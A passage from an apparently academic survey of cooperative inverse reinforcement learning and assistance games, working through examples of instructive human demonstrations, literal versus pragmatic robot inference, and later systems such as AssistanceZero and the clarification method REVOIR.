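The coordinator learns something about θ from every action the human takes, because it knows the rule that produced the action. The robot sees the same actions and can work out the same rule, so it has the same belief about θ. An optimal policy for a POMDP can depend on only the current belief, not the history that led to it. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the world state and its belief about θ, and the human's action depends on these and the true θ.

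One NIPS reviewer thought the proof was either wrong or unclear, because the robot simulates the coordinator even though the coordinator also instructs the human. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a version that answers the objection. In it, the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can work out the full instruction independently and carry out their own half.

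The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small, but the coordinator must choose among |Aᴿ|·|Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible instructions at each step, where |Aᴿ| and |Aᴴ| are the numbers of actions available to the robot and the human, and |Θ| is the number of possible rewards. With four actions each and ten possible rewards, that is about 4.2 million instructions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later used the human's full knowledge of the game to avoid this growth.

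### A lesson followed by a job

Apprenticeship CIRL, the version of the game closest to ordinary IRL, has two phases. The players take turns acting in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase.

Once deployment starts, the robot gets no more information about θ, so its best option is to maximise the reward averaged over its belief about θ. If the reward is linear in θ, this means acting as if θ equalled its mean under that belief.

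The robot's inference should depend on how the human behaved during the lesson. Suppose the human acts as an expert who takes whichever action earns the most immediate reward and ignores its effect on the robot. The robot's best response, the policy that earns the most given this fixed human policy, is to run IRL on the human's actions and then act on its mean estimate of the reward. Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL make the corresponding inference for a human who makes occasional mistakes.

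IRL is therefore the right method when the human ignores the robot. But this human also receives the reward from the deployment phase, so they have a reason to take the robot into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in some games, the human's best response to an IRL robot is not the expert behaviour that the robot assumes. If E is the expert policy and br(x) is the best response to x, then br(br(E)) ≠ E in those games.

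### Paperclips and staples

The proof uses an example with one action for each player. The human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior on θ. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Making 90 staples then has an expected value of 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each, so the robot makes staples. It makes 50 of each only if the human makes one of each.

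Now suppose that θ is 0.49. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less, but the robot's mixed batch is worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

The human is therefore choosing, in effect, among 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. The 92 staples are worth 92(1 − θ) and the mixture is worth 51, so the mixture is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being better at 51/92, or about 0.554. The human's best response is to make one of each whenever θ lies between these values. The robot has no reason to change its policy in reply, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

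A human who cared only about informing the robot would instead have each of the three signals cover a third of the range, since this makes the robot's estimate of θ most accurate on average under a uniform prior. The table compares this lesson with the other two. The total reward is both players' combined reward, averaged over θ, and the error is the mean squared difference between θ and the robot's estimate.

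| Human's policy | Makes one of each when θ is | Total reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | exactly 0.5 | 69.00 | 0.021 |
| Best response to IRL | between 0.446 and 0.554 | 69.27 | 0.015 |
| Most accurate lesson | between 0.333 and 0.667 | 68.11 | 0.009 |

The most accurate lesson yields the least reward, even less than not trying to teach. Most of the shortfall comes from the robot's own output, which is worth 66.67 on average after the accurate lesson and 67.50 after watching an expert. Only a small part comes from reward the human gives up during the lesson. When θ is 0.35, for example, the robot should make 90 staples, but the accurate lesson doesn't distinguish this case from θ = 0.5, so the robot makes the mixed batch. Squared error counts every improvement in the estimate equally, but the robot's decision depends only on where θ lies relative to two thresholds.

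The gain from the best lesson is also small, at 0.27, or 0.4% of the total. Even if the robot were told θ outright while the human worked as an expert, the total would reach only 69.28. Teaching changes the robot's behavior only when θ is in the middle 11% of the range, where it adds 2.5 on average.

These results depend on the numbers in the example, and accuracy and reward do not always conflict in a CIRL game. If the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, an expert's total would still be 69.00, but the best response would earn 71.45. The human would then make one of each when θ was between 0.337 and 0.663, which is almost an even split of the range into thirds. The most accurate lesson would earn only about 0.001 less than the highest-earning one.

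### Is it only because the robot has different options?

Another reviewer asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different actions to choose from. In this example, it does. If the robot faced exactly the same choice as the human, it could do as well as possible by copying the expert's action, so teaching would not improve its performance.

However, a different starting point can have the same effect as different actions. Take the six-cell grid and suppose that the white weight is −1 and the grey weight is equally likely to be −3 or −1.1. The human demonstrates a route from the bottom middle cell, and the robot must then find its way out from the top right. An expert goes left and then up in either case, because the route through the grey cell gives 0.09 less reward even when the grey weight is −1.1, so the robot learns nothing from the demonstration. It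 acts on the mean grey weight of −2.05 and goes straight through the grey cell, which gives 0.41 less reward than the best route if the weight is −3.

The players can do better by agreeing that the human will go through the grey cell when the weight is −1.1. The human then loses 0.09 in half of the games, and the robot avoids a loss of 0.41 in the other half, for an average gain of 0.16. SCOT cannot produce this demonstration because it shows only optimal runs, and the optimal run from the bottom middle is the same under both weights. SCOT would start from the top right instead, but here the human cannot choose where to start.

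The agreement matters because two policies can be best responses to each other without being the best pair. Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example in which the human teaches the robot in a place without lava. The human can take either of two equally good routes, and the robot must later choose between a version of the place with lava and one without. The robot does not know whether the human likes or dislikes lava. If the human picks a route at random, the robot can only guess, and neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If they agree that one route means "I like lava" and the other means "I dislike it", the robot always chooses correctly, and the human loses no reward by signaling.

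The opposite code would work equally well, so the players need a way to agree on one. Shafto and colleagues' equations for teaching and learning have the same ambiguity. A third NIPS reviewer asked for more discussion of games with several equilibria, which the 2016 paper left to future work. Its optimal policy pair gives the best result the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ.

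### Learning as the goal or as a means

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that efficient learning is the objective in machine teaching, whereas in CIRL both players maximise reward, and efficient learning follows when it helps them do so. They also describe Cakmak and Lopes's method, which picks the starting states that leave the learner least uncertain, as an approximate policy for the human in a CIRL game.

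How much the two approaches differ depends on how the machine teacher measures success. In the paperclip example, a teacher who wants an accurate estimate of θ would split the range into thirds and lose more than 1 point of reward. Brown and Niekum measure policy loss, the reward lost when the learner acts on what it has inferred. A teacher who minimised the robot's policy loss would make one of each when θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, the range in which the mixed batch is the robot's best choice. The total reward would then be within 0.0002 of the optimum.

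The small remaining difference comes from the reward the human gives up during the lesson. The human in the CIRL game gives up slightly less by making one of each over a slightly narrower range. This loss hardly matters when the lesson involves two items and the job involves 90, but it would matter if the lesson were expensive or dangerous, or if the robot were going to work only briefly. Machine teaching can also include teaching costs, as Brown and Niekum point out, but the person who sets up the problem has to choose them, whereas in CIRL they are already part of the reward.

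In CIRL, the human also has a reason to leave out things that SCOT would teach. If the robot in the six-cell grid will only start in the bottom left cell, next to the exit, the human gains nothing by teaching it to avoid the grey cell when starting elsewhere. The human may also deliberately behave suboptimally, as in the lesson with the grey weight of −1.1, whereas a machine teacher that must demonstrate an optimal policy cannot.

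The table compares CIRL with the other approaches. Kamalaruban and colleagues observe that most work on machine teaching selects all the examples at once, so adaptive teaching has its own row.

| Approach | Who knows the reward | Who chooses what the learner sees | What they optimise | What each assumes about the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive IRL | demonstrator | nobody; the demonstrator just does the task | how well the inferred reward explains the behaviour | the learner assumes near-optimal behaviour; the demonstrator ignores the learner |
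| Active IRL | demonstrator | learner, by asking questions | information or reduction in loss per question | the learner assumes near-optimal answers |
| Machine teaching | teacher | teacher, in advance | the cost of reaching a target | the teacher knows the learning algorithm; the learner usually assumes ordinary behaviour |
| Adaptive assisted IRL | teacher | teacher, after each lesson | progress per demonstration | the teacher knows or estimates the learner's current state; the learner usually assumes ordinary behaviour |
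| CIRL | human | both, through their actions | the reward both players receive | each knows the other's policy |

The last entry is the most demanding. Machine teaching requires the teacher to have an accurate model of the learner, but an optimal CIRL pair also requires the robot to interpret the human's actions as the human intends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be feasible to program both players to follow a coordinated policy when one is a person.

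### Computing an instructive demonstration

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for something more modest than an optimal pair. They fix the robot's policy, assume it runs an IRL algorithm that matches feature counts, and approximate the human's best response. The reward is linear in known features, R = θ·φ(s). The human chooses the run τ with the largest value of

θ·φ(τ) − c‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

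Here φ(τ) is the feature count of the run, and c sets how much the human values informing the robot over earning reward during the lesson. The term φ_θ is the feature count the robot would expect on average from a demonstrator with the true θ. When c is zero, the rule picks the expert's run. As c grows, it favours runs that look typical of θ to the robot, even if they earn less.

The demonstrator tries to match φ_θ because a maximum entropy learner searches for weights that reproduce the feature count it observed. If the demonstration's feature count is exactly φ_θ, the true weights reproduce it.

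In the six-cell grid with weights (−1, −3), for example, a soft policy that considers only the two routes from the top right goes through the grey cell 40% of the time. An expert never does, so flawless demonstrations lead this learner to exaggerate the penalty. A human who cared only about matching φ_θ would go through the grey cell in 40% of runs, and the learner would then barely move away from the true weights.

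Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the human give only one run, so the human has to bring its feature counts close to the average of many runs. They note that the correct penalty would be the reward the robot later loses by acting on its estimate. Calculating that loss takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out what the robot would infer and do after each candidate run, so they use the squared distance between feature counts instead.

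### The navigation experiment

They tested the rule in a simulated grid. Each feature was highest at one point and decreased with distance, and both players knew where these points were. The human started in the middle of the grid and controlled the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then inferred θ with maximum entropy IRL and acted alone to maximise the inferred reward. In the thesis version, it started this second half from a random position.

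Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate an example in which the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is but little else. The instructive demonstration visits both areas, which gives the robot a much more accurate estimate of the rewards across the whole map.

The full experiment used maps with three or ten features and 500 randomly drawn reward parameters for each. The human was either an expert or followed the instructive rule, with c set beforehand by cross-validation. The table gives three measures, and lower is better for all of them. Regret is the robot's policy loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, compares the behaviour that a maximum entropy model predicts under the inferred and true rewards. The distance is between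 the inferred and true rewards.

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Divergence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstration reduced regret by 98% with three features and by 73% with ten. With ten features, it reduced the distance between the inferred and true rewards by only 13%. Regret presumably fell much more than this distance because the demonstration corrected the parts of the reward that mattered for the robot's behaviour.

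The 2016 paper says that the gap between the two demonstrations is especially large with ten features, where a good demonstration has more to convey. Its table, which covers three and ten features, gives little support for this. The gap in regret is about the same in both cases (11.1 and 11.8), and the other two gaps are larger with three features. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports the same figures but concludes the opposite, that three features are easier to teach.

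All three measures describe the robot after the lesson, and none includes the reward the human gave up to teach. The experiment therefore shows that instructive demonstrations teach this robot better, but not how much they raise the reward that the human and robot earn together, which is what the players in a CIRL game are supposed to maximise.

The thesis also varies how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. Regret is lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same demonstration for many different rewards, so the human cannot signal which one is true. If the robot allows for some mistakes, the human can convey more about the reward.

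### Would people teach this way?

A NIPS reviewer wondered whether the experiment favoured the instructive human by allowing only one demonstration. The concern seems reasonable, because an expert who went to the nearest high-reward area from several starting points might reveal both such areas without taking a detour. The advantage of instructive over expert behaviour may therefore be largest when demonstrations are scarce and the human cannot control where the demonstrations start, but the experiment did not vary either condition.

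Another reviewer doubted that the model would be useful in practice without an experiment on real data. The simulated human knew the robot's learning algorithm, its features and how it would respond to any run. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, similarly argues that in robotics a person may find it easier to perform a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns.

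Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more optimistic, at least about experienced users, whom they expect to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less reward. They also warn designers not to assume expert behaviour. Ho and colleagues' Show group did give more informative demonstrations, but its members were told to teach and offered a bonus for doing it well. In the paperclip example, a person would have to notice that giving up 0.02 now will bring 4.1 later, and know how the robot will interpret a mixed pair of items.

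## Solving the cooperative game, and the cost of misreading the other player

The paperclip game is small enough to solve by hand. Larger games need an algorithm, and its solution is useful only if real people behave roughly as the algorithm assumes.

### Planning over beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a POMDP, but POMDPs are hard to solve. A robot's plan has to specify its action now and its next action for each action the human might take, because each human action would change the robot's belief about θ differently. If both players have four actions, there are 4 plans for one step, 1,024 for two steps and about 4.4 trillion for three. The imaginary coordinator must also choose among many possible rules for the human at every step.

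Malik and colleagues showed that the planner does not have to search through these rules. Value iteration, a standard method for POMDPs, works backwards from the last step. When the planner comes to an earlier step, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the planner can calculate what each action is worth to them:

Q(s, aᴴ) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s, aᴴ, aᴿ) α(s′)

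Here s includes the true θ, aᴿ is the robot's current action, and α(s′) is the value of the plan that the robot will follow after seeing aᴴ. For each θ, the planner assumes that the human takes the action with the highest Q. This modified Bellman update preserves optimality because the players share a reward. The human's best reply to a given robot plan is therefore also best for both players, so some robot plan and the human's best reply to it are jointly optimal.

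The earlier lesson in the six-cell grid illustrates this. The human goes left or up from the bottom middle cell, and the robot then starts from the top right. The grey weight is equally likely to be −3 or −1.1. The robot has four plans, and the table lists the human's best reply to each.

| Robot's route after "left" | Robot's route after "up" | Human's reply if grey is −3 | Human's reply if grey is −1.1 | Average total reward |
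|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | direct | left | left | −6.37 |
| detour | detour | left | left | −6.81 |
| direct | detour | left | left | −6.37 |
| detour | direct | left | up | −6.20 |

The last plan is the best, and the calculation produces the human's signal without anyone having to propose it. The coordinator would have compared each of the robot's plans with four rules for the human, for a total of 16 combinations. With ten possible weights, it would have compared each plan with 1,024 rules, while the new method would only need to find the better of two actions for each weight.

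The update reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. Malik and colleagues tested it on a cooking game in which only the human knows the recipe. At every step, each player can add one ingredient or wait. With two ingredients and three recipes, standard value iteration took 395 seconds and the updated version took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard version ran out of memory, but the updated version solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

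Extra ingredients caused more difficulty than extra recipes. This is expected, because the update removes the growth due to the number of possible rewards but not the growth in the robot's own plans. For larger games, Malik and colleagues built the same idea into approximate methods, and one of the games they solved had about 10 billion states. They left such games out of their later study with people because an approximate solution may not be optimal.

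### Humans who make mistakes

An optimal pair of policies assumes that the human never errs. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead models a human who chooses actions by a softmax rule with a rationality parameter β. An action's value includes its effect on the robot's belief, so the human tends to teach whenever a better-informed robot would be more useful. The robot accounts for this when it interprets each action. Malik and colleagues' update works with any model in which the human's choices depend on the Q-values, including this one.

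In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, the human wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. The human waits for a turn. A literal robot learns too little from this to change its plan, but a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it helps make soup. The human behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the robot interprets the wait.

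The table shows how often the pair made the right dish when there were four recipes.

| Human's rationality | Human ignores the robot's inference, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfect | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the columns, so these figures do not show what happens when only one of them does, such as when a robot expects teaching but the person is just cooking.

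### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two ways a robot can misread a person. It can treat a teacher as someone merely doing the task, or treat someone merely doing the task as a teacher. They prove that the second pairing never earns more than the first. If U is the reward that both players receive, then

U(teaching human, pragmatic robot) ≥ U(teaching human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, pragmatic robot)

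The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to the teaching human. The second holds because the teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human. The result applies to every game with a shared payoff, however irrational people are, as long as their teaching is no worse than not teaching.

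A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it can become overconfident. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A teacher would walk on the grass to show that this is allowed, so a pragmatic robot that sees a person keep to the pavement concludes that the grass is forbidden. If the person was just walking and had no preference, they chose the pavement at random, and their choice doesn't justify the robot's firm conclusion.

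The ranking supports a literal robot if the aim is to avoid the worst outcome, since that robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's. It is less informative about which robot is better on average. The designer chooses the robot but not the person, so it is more useful to compare the two robots with the same person. The pragmatic robot does better than the literal one with a teacher and worse with a literal person, and the theorem does not establish which difference is larger.

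Malik and colleagues' simulations are an example of both. The table shows how often the human and robot made the right dish in a version with three ingredients and four recipes, when the human made softmax errors and the robot expected such errors.

| | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 48% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 41% | 97% |

The results match Milli and Dragan's ranking. But the pragmatic robot gains 22 percentage points with a teacher and loses only 7 or 8 with a literal human, so in this game it is the better choice if people teach more than about a quarter of the time. The table also shows that the human's behaviour affects the results more than the robot's interpretation of it does.

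### What people's demonstrations showed

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, in which some people were teaching and others were only playing. Each robot had to pick the right reward function out of eight. With people who were only playing, the pragmatic robot did worst, as the theory predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. It had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

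One explanation is that some people asked to teach did not. The teaching model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which the other 30% behaved literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The real demonstrations must have differed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more.

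A more accurate model of people does not always improve reward inference. A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's actions far better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot inferred rewards no more accurately when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan use a small example to explain how this can happen. It has two equally likely rewards and three behaviours, x₁, x₂ and x₃. In nine observations, the first reward produced x₁ twice and x₂ once, and the second produced x₂ twice and x₃ four times.

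| | Probability of x₂ under the first reward | Probability of x₂ under the second reward | Probability of x₃ under the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as Model 2 does, mainly because it predicts the frequency of x₃ correctly. Only the second reward can produce x₃, so a robot using either model identifies the reward when it sees x₃. The inferences differ only for x₂, which is neutral under Model 1 but correctly counts as evidence for the second reward under Model 2. The robot therefore assigns a higher probability to all nine true rewards together with Model 2 (0.148) than with Model 1 (0.125). (The formula printed for Model 2 has an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison.) Inference depends on how the probability of the same behaviour differs between rewards,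 and a model can get this wrong even if it predicts behaviour well overall.

A small pilot study by Malik and colleagues was more favourable to pragmatic robots. Twelve people, ten of whom had a technical background, cooked with a pragmatic virtual robot, which expected them to teach it, and with another that did not. The pragmatic robot was clearly more successful only in the hardest version, with five recipes, but ten participants preferred it. Although the experimenters had told participants which robot expected teaching, many said they had behaved similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

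### A ceiling on the literal robot's belief

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026). They argue that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it, however skilled the person is.

In one example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, with the human going first. They have already stacked one block on another, and each has one left to place. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The reward is 1 for each correct block and -1 for each wrong one.

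Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability b, and the human places a block at the side. A literal robot imagines an expert working alone. If this expert never makes mistakes, they place the block at the side with probability 1 when they want the wide shape. When they want the tall shape, either position is correct, so the probability is ½. By Bayes' rule,

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

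With a prior of 0.2, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to 0.33, because an expert who wanted the tall shape could have made the same move. Assuming a more rational human cannot raise it further, since the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

The robot's best action is to complete whichever shape it thinks more likely, so it needs a belief above 0.5 to place its block at the side. The formula gives less than 0.5 whenever b is below 1/3. A human who wants the wide shape then ends up with the tall one whichever move they make. If they place a block at the side, the robot puts one on top. If they place a block on top, the robot takes this as proof that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side.

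The ceiling applies to a single action. If the human could make further, equally ambiguous moves, each would double the odds of the wide shape, raising its probability from a prior of 0.2 to 0.33, then 0.5, then 0.67. A literal robot therefore does worst when it has to act early or cannot undo its actions.

### One round of reasoning

A pragmatic robot can overcome the ceiling by reasoning through four levels.

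1. The solitary expert does the task without considering the robot.
2. The literal robot interprets the human as a solitary expert. It usually takes the action that seems best, but sometimes makes a mistake.
3. The teaching human predicts how the literal robot would respond to each move and chooses accordingly.
4. The pragmatic robot interprets the human as this teacher.

Suppose the prior for the wide shape is 0.2 and the literal robot is fairly noisy (a softmax parameter of 1). If the human places a block at the side, the robot also places one at the side with probability 0.34. If the human places a block on top, the robot mistakenly adds another on top with probability 0.12. The table gives the expected reward of each move.

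| Human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the tall shape now prefers to place the block on top, because that leaves the literal robot less uncertain about the goal. The human makes a different move for each goal, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can be certain that the human wants the wide shape. It places its own block at the side, and the pair earn the full 2 points.

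This reasoning depends on the literal robot's occasional mistakes. If that robot always chose the action that seemed best, it would build the tall shape whatever the human did, and the human would have no reason to prefer either move. With a softmax parameter of 10, the two moves differ in value by only about 0.003 for either shape. A perfectly rational human would still choose the better move, but a real person might not notice the difference.

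Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in action-separable games, where the teaching human's best moves for one goal are never best for another. The human must also be able to signal the goal without losing reward, so that the pair can earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better than that, so further rounds cannot help. Once the values of the game with a known goal are available, the time to find the policies grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

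These conditions exclude many games. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so the human must have at least as many actions as there are goals. The paperclip game fails the second condition, because a human who makes one paperclip and one staple when θ is 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward. Lazarski and Fisac leave games in which one action fits several goals to future work.

Their results for the block game are calculated, without human participants. They confirm that as the human's assumed rationality rises, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty. The pragmatic robot's advantage is smaller when the human is less rational. With a prior of 0.2 and the same noisy literal robot, their formulas give the pragmatic robot a belief of 0.71 after a block at the side if the human's rationality parameter is 5. If the parameter is 1,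 the belief is 0.31, which is below the literal robot's ceiling.

### How far the reply meets the objection

The reply shows that a literal robot can be too hard to influence. If the human in the block game wants the wide shape and the robot thinks that's unlikely, the literal robot always builds the wrong shape and the pragmatic robot always builds the right one. This is true even if the human isn't trying to teach, because a solitary expert would also place the block at the side. Lazarski and Fisac conclude that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome, whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate.

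Milli and Dragan's objection concerns the other case, in which a literal human wants the tall shape. This human places a block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then takes it as a signal for the wide shape, and the pair build something wrong. The table shows the expected reward when the prior of 0.2 is correct, the human makes no mistakes and each robot takes the action it considers best.

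| | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot gains 0.4 with a teacher and loses 0.4 with a literal human, so it is the better choice only if people teach more than half the time. With a prior of 0.01, it would gain 0.02 and lose 0.97, so people would have to teach 98% of the time for it to be the better choice. The case for the pragmatic robot is therefore strongest when its prior may be badly wrong, since the human then has to be able to overrule it. The reply has no data on how often people teach in the way the robot expects.

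### Building houses in Minecraft

All these games have few possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested a much larger assistance game, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human and an assistant share a space of 11×10×10 cells, and only the human can see the plan of the house they are meant to build. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1. The assistant is tested on houses that were not used in training.

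Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and train the assistant to be the best response to it. They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but the resulting assistants did little or nothing. Most of an assistant's guesses early in training are wrong and lose points, so it learns to stop building. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and the search uses these predictions to estimate what each of the assistant's moves would earn.

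With one simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house, and the human needed 191 actions, compared with 200 alone. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27% and reduced the human's actions to 158. Together, they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the human alone.

The choice of human model mattered too. Models trained only to maximise reward built faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Models trained to imitate people predicted them best but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a combination called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but stays close to the imitation model. Its predictions were slightly worse than those of pure imitation, but it built at a human pace and seemed to produce the best assistants. This fits Milli and Dragan's warning that the most predictive model of a person is not always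 the most useful one.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One predicted what the human would do next, as code completion tools do, and the other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. Each built about 2–3% of the house and saved the simulated human about five actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero built 26% and saved 66. They did not compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual last stage in training chatbots, because it is hard to judge a single Minecraft move in isolation.

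In a study with real players, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in random order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

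The simulated human in this work does not set out to teach. Laidlaw and colleagues define the human's policy as depending only on the state and the goal, and cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that an optimal policy of this form exists. But in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 result, the human's action can also depend on the robot's belief, which a teacher needs to know to choose a useful lesson. The imitation models' actions do depend on earlier events, and half of their training data came from people working with a human assistant, so they may reproduce some habits of teaching. But they are fixed before the assistant's training begins, so they cannot learn to signal to it. Corrections don't require an intention to teach either, since breaking a wrong block itself earns a point.

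AssistanceZero therefore shows that a machine can learn to be a good partner in a complex game for a human whose policy is fixed. It does not address whether a human and a machine could develop a shared code on this scale.

### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, given the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that merely fooled the user would therefore receive little reward. An assistant unsure of the goal would also have a reason to ask about it.

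*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) applies the framework to existing language models without further training. Its method, REVOIR, decides whether to ask the user a question or act on the request immediately. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how well it could act after hearing them, and subtracts a penalty for asking and answering. It asks only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting immediately.

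For example, suppose that one interpretation has a probability of 70%, that the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.2 but always reveals the right interpretation. Asking is worth 0.8 and acting is worth 0.7, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong action for a loss of 0.1, acting first is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, which is better than asking.

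On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased ordinary reasoning models' effort on each request, the models generally asked for less clarification.

As in the Minecraft work, the assistant uses a fixed model of the user to plan. REVOIR's planning model differs from the one that plays the user in the tests, so the assistant has to handle some error in its predictions. But both are language models, and neither chooses its request to help the assistant's inference. The user reveals more only by answering questions or correcting mistakes.

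## People as the learners of a machine's reward

Most of the learners discussed so far have been machines that infer what a person wants, but people can also learn a machine's reward function. For example, people who work around a delivery robot need to predict when it will drive through mud and when it will take a detour. The robot can help by showing them demonstrations from which they can infer its reward function.

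The robot could also tell people its reward weights. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) point out in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people would still have to work out the best behaviour from the numbers, which is hard when there are many features. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

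Nobody knows exactly how people draw conclusions from demonstrations, so researchers guess at a model of that process, choose demonstrations that would teach a learner who fits the model, and test how well people can then predict the machine's behaviour.

### A car that shows how it drives

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) compared several such models using a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward was a weighted sum of five features, including its distance from another car and how sharply it accelerated. The teaching algorithm chose from 21,216 traffic situations and showed the car driving optimally in each one it picked. It added situations one at a time, always choosing the one that most increased the probability the modelled person assigned to the true weights.

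If the person is an exact IRL learner, one example is enough. In the six-cell grid, infinitely many weights lead to the same route, but a car's path can vary by tiny amounts. Huang and colleagues' algorithm found a situation in which every other candidate set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. A person cannot see such small differences, so the other models let the person keep a candidate θ if its best path is close to the observed one. In one version, the person rejects θ once the distance d between the paths exceeds a threshold. In the other, θ becomes gradually less likely, in proportion to exp(−λd), where λ sets how quickly. Huang and colleagues tried three measures of distance:

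- how much reward the observed path would lose if θ were the true weights
- how far apart the two paths are on the road, on average
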